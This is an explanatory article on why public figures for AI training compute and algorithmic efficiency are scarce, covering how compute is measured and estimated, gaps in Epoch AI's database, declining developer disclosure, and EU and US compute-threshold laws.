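# Why data on AI training compute and algorithmic efficiency are scarce

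## The quantities researchers try to measure

An AI model learns by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, through a long run of arithmetic on specialised chips. Developers have made models more capable by using more computation in each training run and by finding methods that get more out of the same computation. Researchers have to separate these two contributions to work out how fast AI is advancing, or what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. They need data on how much computation went into training each model, how much went into developing the methods behind it, and how much computation those methods save. Few public data exist on any of these quantities.

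### Counting computation

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part. Researchers call computation counted this way "compute". *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, gives compute in FLOP, and in integer operations for some older models that worked in whole numbers.

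Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Most of it has traditionally gone to pre-training, the first phase, in which the model learns general patterns from a massive collection of text. Post-training covers the later phases, which shape how the model behaves and reasons, often with much smaller and more selective data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed post-training techniques and found that they typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training run. Developers now use far more compute to teach models to reason after pre-training, so that ratio is a poor guide to recent models, and a figure for pre-training alone leaves out more than it used to.

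People who quote a model's training compute usually mean the compute used in the final run, which produced the released version. Research compute is what the developer used for experiments along the way, including failed runs, and it can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. That leaves roughly $4.5 billion for research compute, though the estimate covers only one company in one year. When research compute is this large a share of the total, a competitor who learns which experiments worked can skip many of the others and build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost.

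Hardware capacity is the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated both capacity and total operations for a series of research papers, and two of his cases show why one cannot substitute for the other. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying today's large language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with a capacity of 85 trillion FLOP per second. That machine would have needed about five and a half days at full speed, and longer in practice, because real training runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, required nearly 600 times as much capacity but a negligible number of operations, because its developers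 needed a large cluster to test it but did not need to train whole models.

Barnett's figures describe the compute it took to develop a method, but "compute requirement" also commonly means the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the second meaning when it estimates how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell between 2012 and 2023. Training to a fixed standard now takes less compute, while the experiments behind new methods take more. Someone who confuses the two requirements could easily read evidence that training needs less compute as good news for researchers with few chips.

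### Comparing two methods

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers need a common unit to compare methods that improve different skills, because five extra points on one test may reflect a bigger advance than five on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed training compute as that unit. In their procedure, researchers produce one model with the old method and a better one with the new method, using the same amount of compute, C, for each. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the better model. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, so a gain of 5 means the old method would have needed five times as much compute. Both methods have to use their compute as well as they can, or the ratio will partly measure how badly the baseline was run.

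In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replace this single number with a function of compute. A newer method B has a gain of f(C) over an older method A if a model trained by B with compute C/f(C) performs as well as a model trained by A with compute C. For example, if f(10^22) = 5, B needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP to match the performance A reaches with 10^22 FLOP.

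The function allows the gain to be larger in big training runs than in small ones, as experiments suggest it is for some methods. The two definitions agree if the gain is the same at every scale, but otherwise it matters which budget a quoted number refers to. The procedure of Davidson and colleagues starts from the new method's budget C and works up to the old method's budget C′, so in the notation of Gundlach and colleagues its result is f(C′), not f(C). If method A levels off below the performance that B reaches, no amount of compute will let it catch up, and the gain at that level is undefined.

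The size of a gain also depends on the test. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following, above 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many more. They ran no experiments of their own, and often they could show only that an improved model had beaten a larger unimproved one, which gives a lower bound on the gain.

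The hard step is finding C′, since few people will pay to train outdated models at ever larger sizes until one of them matches a new one. A scaling law offers a way round this. It is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from, and so lets a researcher calculate how far the old method would have had to grow. Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study, start from a widely used version:

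L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, and the researcher fits the other constants. An ablation experiment measures the same gain more directly. The researcher removes or replaces one component of a method, retrains the model, and finds how much this changes the compute needed to reach a fixed error.

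Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain over some reference method. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, round numbers not far from published estimates. After two years, compute has grown by a factor of 16 and efficiency by a factor of 9, so effective compute has grown 144-fold. A developer still using the original methods would need 144 times the original compute to do as well. On a logarithmic scale, added compute accounts for about 56% of that growth and better methods for 44%.

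Multiplying compute by efficiency is only valid if the efficiency gain does not depend on the amount of compute. It is also misleading for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, points out in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that the usual count includes the small model's compute but omits the large model's, which makes distillation look like a big efficiency gain. Ho also questions the term "algorithmic progress", the usual name for the growth of efficiency over time, because he thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data.

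Forecasters use these numbers to judge when AI systems might reach a given level of ability, and Gundlach and colleagues note that many forecasts assume efficiency will keep rising smoothly. Economists of research want to know how much further research raises efficiency. They measure this with the returns to research, a number r such that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power r. Efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. In the models economists commonly use, AI systems that did the research themselves could set off self-accelerating progress if r were above 1. The same data matter to governments because of compute thresholds. Barnett describes proposals under which developers would have to report training runs above a certain size, accept monitoring, or in some cases not carry them out. A threshold fixed in FLOP covers less each year as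 methods improve. If efficiency triples annually, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, and a threshold of 10^25 would no longer cover it.

### What a dataset needs

To estimate algorithmic progress from existing models, a researcher needs each model's release date, its training compute, and a measure of its capability.

The date is the easiest quantity to find, though it is seldom exactly the one the researcher wants. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues used the publication date, which is when outsiders learned of a model. The developer may have finished training months earlier, and may have had the method even longer. These delays matter when efficiency is changing quickly. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a model published four months after training will look about 1.4 times less advanced for its time than it was.

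Capability is harder to measure. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, but most benchmarks work only over a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Its later models o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark is called saturated when strong models all score near the maximum, and most become saturated within years or even months. A researcher who wants to compare a model from 2018 with one from 2025 may therefore find no benchmark that gives informative scores for both.

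Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score that seems attainable. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. They used this ratio, R, to calculate a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks released in the previous two years, about 43% were already saturated.

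The figure of 29 depends a lot on how Akhtar and colleagues accounted for test length. Uncertainty normally shrinks as a test gets longer, so to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. For example, a benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% has an index of about 0.8 (highly saturated) when counted as 100 questions, but practically zero when counted in full. When they reran the analysis with full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore much better evidence than the count. The index also does not distinguish benchmarks that models have mastered from those on which they are all stuck at a similar low score, and both kinds leave gaps in the record of progress at the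 frontier.

Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used old collections of text, Penn Treebank and two sets drawn from Wikipedia, because people had been testing language models on them for many years. This gave them a continuous record but a narrow measure, since predicting the next word of an encyclopaedia article is quite different from what people now use these models for. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues instead combines many short-lived benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets one number for its capability and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. The links between benchmarks come from models tested on several of them, and there are few of these. The dataset has 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for its 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or fewer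 than one in five, even after its compilers dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

Training compute is missing most often because nobody outside the developer knows it. An outsider can sometimes work it out from a model's size and the amount of its training data, but only if the developer has published both. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models, but only about 231 had a suitable test score, a date, a parameter count and a dataset size. They left out about 50 of these so that no paper would contribute more than three models. Records of post-training are even scarcer. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend, and none of the estimates of progress that Ho reviewed for Epoch AI fully captures the gains from that phase.

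## Why developers rarely publish training compute

Most of what outsiders know about training compute comes from Epoch AI's public database, and more than half of the models in it have no compute figure. The database now covers more than 3,700 models, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a page that republishes part of it. A detailed count of the gaps exists for a slightly earlier version. Malik (2026), in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, counted the empty cells in every column of the March 2026 file for a course at the University of Calgary. Of its 3,237 models, 1,379 (43%) had a value for training compute. Malik's counts for the columns that bear on compute were:

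| Information about the model | Models with a value | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 3,219 | 0.6% |
| Number of parameters | 2,091 | 35.4% |
| Training compute | 1,379 | 57.4% |
| Size of training data | 1,323 | 59.1% |
| Type of chip | 1,163 | 64.1% |
| Number of chips | 837 | 74.1% |
| Training time | 547 | 83.1% |
| Fine-tuning compute | 259 | 92.0% |
| Chip-hours | 215 | 93.4% |
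| Utilisation | 61 | 98.1% |
| Post-training compute | 1 | almost 100% |

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, are among the most useful figures a developer can publish, but they are available for only about one model in fifteen. The separate column for post-training compute has a single entry.

Compute figures are only slightly more common for better-known models. *Historical Baseline* (2026) examines Epoch AI's smaller file of notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or were widely used. In the version of 2 May 2026, it counts 521 models with a compute figure out of 1,011. Each year from 2018 to 2025 has at least 30 models with a figure. The year 2026 has two, but that count covers only four months and will rise as Epoch AI catches up. The counts deserve some caution because an automated pipeline produced the analysis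 and it has no named human author, although the total of 1,011 is close to the 981 notable models that Malik found two months earlier.

All these counts overstate how much developers disclose, because when a developer gives no figure, Epoch AI adds its own estimate where it can. Our World in Data labels a figure "reported by the developer" if Epoch AI recorded a developer's statement as one of its sources, and "estimated by Epoch AI" otherwise. The 1,379 figures in Malik's count are therefore an upper limit on what developers had reported. Developers have reported almost no figures for leading American models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that nobody can fully substantiate recent comparisons between American and Chinese models, because developers haven't directly reported the compute for the American ones. Meta did publish a figure for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024,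 so that claim is slightly too strong, but it holds for the leading companies.

Training compute figures are hardest to find for the newest closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the same summary, frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. If that trend had continued, the largest run 14 months after Grok 4's release would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers may have slowed down, but it seems likelier that outsiders lack the information to estimate the newer runs. The summary might also be out of date, as its model count is.

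Readers can easily mistake gaps in the data for a sign that models have stopped growing. Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. It attributes at least part of this plateau to missing data, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models.

### How disclosure declined

Developers used to treat compute as an ordinary part of a paper's methods. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the parameters, training data and total compute for every version trained. The largest took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model gave the model's size, the amount of training data, the number of chips (6,144 of Google's own design) and their utilisation (about 46%).

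OpenAI changed its practice in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report does include a curve that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, some trained with only a ten-thousandth of the compute. The horizontal axis is in units of GPT-4's own training compute, so readers can see that the prediction worked but cannot work out any model's compute in FLOP. Epoch AI still bases its figure for GPT-4's training compute on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

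Two months later, Google said in its PaLM 2 report that it was withholding details of the model's size and architecture. The practice then spread to most leading models. When Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute inside and outside China, its dataset had no estimate for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024. Its researchers had to infer the compute of 11 models from benchmark scores.

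Developers have also become less likely to release training code. According to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models had open training code as lacked it in 2020. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code and only 4 with code under an open-source licence.

### Developers of open models

Some companies that let anyone download their models also publish how much compute they used to train them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pre-trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's documentation adds that training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Outsiders can check the FLOP figure against the chip-hours. At the chip's peak speed, those hours would have yielded about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so Meta's figures imply a utilisation of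 roughly 35%, which is plausible for a run of that size.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, goes further and breaks down the total by phase. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, an extra stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Almost every other entry in Epoch AI's database lacks this kind of breakdown.

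Disclosures about later models have been less complete. Meta gave chip-hours for its Llama 4 models in 2025 but, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out, issued no technical report. News reports suggest that DeepSeek trained V4, its 2026 successor to V3, on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no mention of Huawei's chips in DeepSeek's model documentation or technical reports, which leaves outsiders unsure what hardware V4 was trained on.

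Ríos and colleagues studied the roughly 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They searched each model's description, its code repository and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training, and found none for more than 40% of the models. The true share could be lower, because they may have missed some disclosures. It could also be higher, because they accepted references to Nvidia's programming software as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, and a developer might mention that software only to explain how to run the finished model. For closed models, they cite Epoch AI's data, which list training hardware for 38% of the notable ones, including cases where Epoch AI got the information from someone other than the developer.

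Developers can release a model's parameters and still disclose little else about it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), an annual assessment, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their leading models and the business around them. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 in the 2025 edition, although both release models for download. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, shared last place with 14.

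*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The index's average score also fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that drop is a poor measure of how much companies' behaviour changed. The assessors rewrote the indicators in 2025 and applied a stricter standard for what counts as disclosure. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, whose scores average 21.5. The other nine companies averaged about 48, so the four additions account for nearly half of the drop. The finding about compute is more reliable because it compares subjects within one year under one set of rules.

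### Competition

OpenAI listed competition first among its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing.

If OpenAI disclosed the total FLOP used to train GPT-4, rivals could estimate how much they needed to spend to match it and measure how good OpenAI's methods were, although they would not learn how to build the model. Suppose a rival used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that performs as well as GPT-4. If OpenAI disclosed that it had used 2 × 10^25, the rival would learn that its own methods needed three times as much compute, and that it would be worth trying to find out why or hiring someone who knew. Customers could also use the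 figure to estimate the training cost and press for lower prices.

The pattern of disclosure mostly fits this explanation, since secrecy grew as models became products. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, a paid connection that lets customers use a model without having a copy of it. Meta, which earns its money from advertising and gave Llama 3 away, had less to lose by describing how it trained the model.

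DeepSeek is harder to explain in this way, because it does sell access to its models and published its chip-hours anyway. But it had something to gain from publishing them. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, V3 cost under $6 million to train, and that figure made DeepSeek famous. Companies that are not transparent in general can still release numbers that make them look good. xAI has one of the two lowest transparency scores, yet it has the largest known training run, partly because it has been eager to publicise the size of its computing cluster.

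If developers publish mainly when a figure is impressively low or high, the figures available to researchers are a biased sample. This would be harder to fix than a shortage of data, because collecting more voluntary disclosures would not remove the bias. Nobody can say how large the bias is without knowing the figures that companies withheld.

Competition also explains developers' secrecy about their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have available, so Epoch's researchers often have to work from electricity capacity and spending instead. Ríos and colleagues note that journalists and the companies themselves have linked both OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Neither company says which chips trained which model or how it divides its work among suppliers, and a buyer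 negotiating with three suppliers has obvious reasons to keep that private.

The competitive argument for secrecy is weakest for older models, because the commercial value of a compute figure should fall as the model ages. By 2026 GPT-4 was far behind the best models, and rivals would have learned little about current methods from its training compute. A developer might still worry that a series of old figures would reveal how quickly its methods had improved. But if competition were the only consideration, at least some companies would probably publish figures after a few years.

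### Security

Developers who cite safety worry that people will copy a dangerous model and misuse it, and that companies in a race will cut corners to keep up with each other. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish its work on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI discussed racing as a risk in the documents it released with GPT-4.

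These arguments are much stronger for withholding training methods than for withholding total training compute. Detailed methods could save a malicious group years of work, while a figure such as 2 × 10^25 FLOP would help only a group that already had the chips and engineers to use it. Publishing the figure might encourage racing by giving competitors a target to beat, but companies already give them one by advertising the model's performance. Google and Anthropic released models of similar ability within about a year of GPT-4 without seeing OpenAI's figure. They might have done so sooner with it, but that timing limits how much the secrecy can have delayed them.

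Chinese developers face a different kind of security problem. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Ríos and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies have obtained some of them illegally. A Chinese developer that names its chips may therefore attract American officials' attention. Naming domestic chips also shows foreign governments how well China's replacements are working. Ríos and colleagues found Huawei's training chips mentioned in the published documentation of only one notable laboratory in their study, Zhipu AI. Politics plausibly explains some of these omissions, but no developer has given it as a reason.

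### Disagreement about what to count

A company that wanted to publish its training compute would first have to decide what to count. A hypothetical developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^24 for post-training, 2 × 10^24 on an earlier attempt that failed, and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data with another model. Depending on which of these it included, it could justify a total from 8 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

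Definitions of training compute vary even in descriptions of Epoch AI's data. Our World in Data's chart description defines it as pre-training plus fine-tuning. In Epoch AI's guide, the total includes pre-training and any earlier model used as a starting point, while compute for fine-tuning goes in a separate column. DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, lists further columns in Epoch AI's file of frontier models for post-training and for compute used in distillation or synthetic data. With so many categories, two careful people could enter the same model differently.

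Developers who publish training figures risk having them misread, as happened to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report stated plainly that the cost of under $6 million covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless quoted that figure in early 2025 as the cost of developing the model. The reported chip-hours also omitted the compute behind DeepSeek's R1 models, whose outputs the company used in V3's post-training. A competitor with larger totals might conclude that any figure it published would invite a misleading comparison.

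Still, the lack of a rule for what to count cannot explain most of the missing figures. DeepSeek and Meta published numbers and said what they covered. Even a developer's figure with a vague scope would improve on outside estimates. In the invented example, the highest total is less than twice the lowest, while Epoch AI classes an outsider's estimate as "confident" if it is probably within a factor of three. The lack of a rule probably matters most for post-training, where developers may run many overlapping experiments on the same model. Even developers who are open about pre-training seldom report anything about post-training compute.

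### Little reward for reporting

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the thousands of less prominent models. Most of the models that Ríos and colleagues examined are free for anyone to download, and many of their developers have no product to protect. More likely, nobody asked for the information, and working it out takes time without bringing extra citations or downloads.

Academic publishing puts some pressure on researchers to disclose compute. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors what computing resources each experiment needed and whether the whole project used more than the paper reports, for example in failed experiments. Authors can decline to provide this information and still have their paper accepted. Most leading developers don't face even this request, because they announce models in blog posts and self-published reports without peer review.

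Peer review may lead developers to disclose more, as it seems to have done with DeepSeek's R1. When the company first described the model in January 2025, it did not say what the training had cost. The version that *Nature* published that September reported the chips used and put the cost of turning the existing V3 model into R1 at $294,000. One case is weak evidence, and DeepSeek may have had its own reasons to release another low number. But requiring a figure for publication would take little effort, and it would reach the many developers who leave the figure out from indifference, though not companies that have no need to publish in a journal.

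### The case for disclosure

The main argument for publishing compute figures is that outsiders need them. Stanford HAI argues that withholding training code keeps outside researchers from reproducing results, auditing how developers built their models and checking safety claims. Compute figures have a narrower use, because researchers need them mainly to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. Ríos and colleagues add that governments need to know which chips trained which models to understand how far their countries depend on foreign suppliers.

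In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI acknowledged the scientific value of transparency and said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against competition and safety. Such advice can help a company decide what to publish, but it doesn't provide data to researchers trying to assemble a dataset.

Developers could address some of the objections by rounding their training compute figures or waiting two years to publish them. Rounding to the nearest power of ten would conceal small advantages in efficiency but still show whether a model used 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Either approach would help researchers studying long-term trends more than it would help competitors, since a ten-year trend would still be visible after considerable rounding. However, rounded figures would be nearly useless for comparing two models released in the same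 month, which is the comparison competitors most want and also the one that would best isolate a difference in methods.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require developers to disclose training compute, but mostly to officials rather than the public. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute and time used for training, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

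The EU AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on further duties, such as testing the model for serious dangers. The largest version of Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, by the usual estimate from model size and training data.

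A legal threshold requires a definition of which compute counts toward it. The Act's preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the Commission issued more detailed guidelines in 2025. Under this definition, the invented developer's model described earlier would be subject to the stricter rules. Pre-training alone used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, but post-training and synthetic data would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it.

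Researchers will see little of this. Officials have to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive. The Act also makes developers give information to businesses that build on their models, but this doesn't have to include training compute, and the summary that developers must publish covers training data. The Commission has to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Researchers could infer from it at most that a listed model's training compute probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and perhaps not even that, because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

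The United States briefly had a reporting rule of its own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. The order did not require anyone to publish the reports, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, which came out the following month. As far as outsiders can tell, no company released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force, though some may have had to report runs that were planned or under way.

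State laws have kept the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest companies must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither document has to include the training compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and also deals mainly with safety plans and incidents.

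Each of these laws makes a developer calculate its training compute, if only to find out whether the law applies. A company that has done the calculation for a regulator cannot easily claim that it would be too much work. The figures researchers lack will increasingly exist in company files, and sometimes in government ones. Researchers without access to those files will still have to estimate the figures from what the developer has revealed about its chips, its data and the length of the training run.

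## How training compute is estimated

The first widely cited collection of training-compute estimates covered only about 15 models. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", included well-known models that had used a lot of compute for their time, if there was enough information to estimate how much. OpenAI's researchers counted operations when a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise worked from the chips and training time. They confirmed most figures with the papers' authors and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. In their data, compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

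*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) used the same methods on 123 models from 1952 to 2022. It counted only compute from the final training run, because papers often leave out earlier runs. In this larger dataset, training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards.

Epoch AI's database grew out of that dataset. *Records*, the guide to the database's columns, counted 3,731 models in November 2026. Of these, 1,128 are notable, 521 used or may have used more than 10^23 FLOP, and 138 are "frontier" models, meaning they were among the largest by training compute when they came out. The rest include models that staff found while researching other subjects, such as AI for biology. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand. They also record how they reached their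 estimates so that readers can check the arithmetic.

Between Malik's count in March 2026 and November, the database grew by 494 models, but the number with a training compute figure rose by only 50, so the share with a figure fell from 43% to 38%.

### Working from the hardware

When a developer has described its hardware, an outsider can multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

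Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. It didn't report the number format, meaning how many bits the chips used to store each number. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, since a large company would probably have used the faster format by then, and took the V100's peak speed for it, 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is:

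2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only one input to this estimate, the number of chip-days. At 50% utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the estimate would be about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) lists rates for large language models from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Researchers have used quite different defaults for models with no published rate. OpenAI assumed 33% in 2018, and the guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, says the researchers often assumed 10%. Assuming 30% instead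 of 10% triples the estimate. The database has a measured rate for only 63 models.

Even a published rate can mislead, because some engineers count only the operations that contribute to training the model, while others count every operation the chip performs, including those it repeats to save memory. Epoch AI records the two rates in separate columns and prefers the first.

Some papers don't name the chip used for training. For these, the 2022 guide recommends using the average peak speed of the chips that other researchers used that year, calculated from 35 publications. The average for 32-bit numbers rises from 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 2018 to 6.8 × 10^13 in 2019. If two identical models were published in December 2018 and January 2019 without naming the chip, their compute estimates would therefore differ by a factor of about seven.

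### Counting the operations

Operation counting needs no information about hardware. In a standard language model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Learning from the token takes about four more. For every layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation costs about as much as running the layer. That gives a total of six:

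training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the data more than once, the token count includes every pass. For the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure. Meta may have used the same formula, so this match is weak evidence that the formula is accurate.

A better test is to apply both methods to the same model. Epoch AI does this for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model with 70 billion parameters. The chip-hours give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation was 40%, and operation counting gives 8.4 × 10^23, about 9% more. OpenAI published both calculations for five of its models. The two results were within 10% of each other for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and within 50% for all five. This agreement is encouraging, but researchers can make the comparison only for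 models with unusually good documentation. OpenAI lacked such documentation for Google's translation system, and multiplied its estimate by about 30 because the production version had used somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times as much data.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers operation counting, which avoids guessing utilisation. But the simple formula has a gap. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to others in the same text, and this takes more work as the text gets longer, without adding any parameters. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, uses a fuller formula:

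C = 6T[L(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

T is the number of training tokens, L the number of layers, d their width, h the width of an inner part of each layer, V the size of the vocabulary, and S the number of tokens the model processes at once. The simple formula leaves out the term 2Sd. In a model with d = 4,096 and h = 11,008, that term adds about 17% to each layer's computation when S is 4,096, but more than 500% when S is 131,072. The error in the total is usually much smaller than that, because developers tend to do most of the training on shorter texts and then train the model briefly to handle long ones.

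Researchers can also count operations with software, though they need to check what it includes. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had to recalculate the compute of some training runs because the counting tool had left out part of the attention mechanism. Other tools count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total.

If a paper gives no operation count but its code is public, an outsider can run the model and count the operations. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) did this to compare its model with rivals. One rival needed about 88 billion operations to process each image, and the 2026 paper multiplied this by the amount of training reported in the rival's paper. Some other papers gave no training time, number of steps or batch size. In one case, the 2026 paper could only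 assume that a model's developers had kept everything else the same as in another system, and it put the model's compute at 5% of that system's.

### Two figures for the original Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, gives an estimate of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for training the larger of its two main models. Epoch AI's estimate for the same model is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a third of the paper's figure.

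Most of the gap comes from utilisation. Vaswani and colleagues trained the model for 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 chips, and multiplied that time by 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each chip. They call this speed an estimate of what the chip can sustain, but it is close to the P100's theoretical peak, so their figure is nearly the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed in that time. At 33% utilisation, the same calculation gives 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

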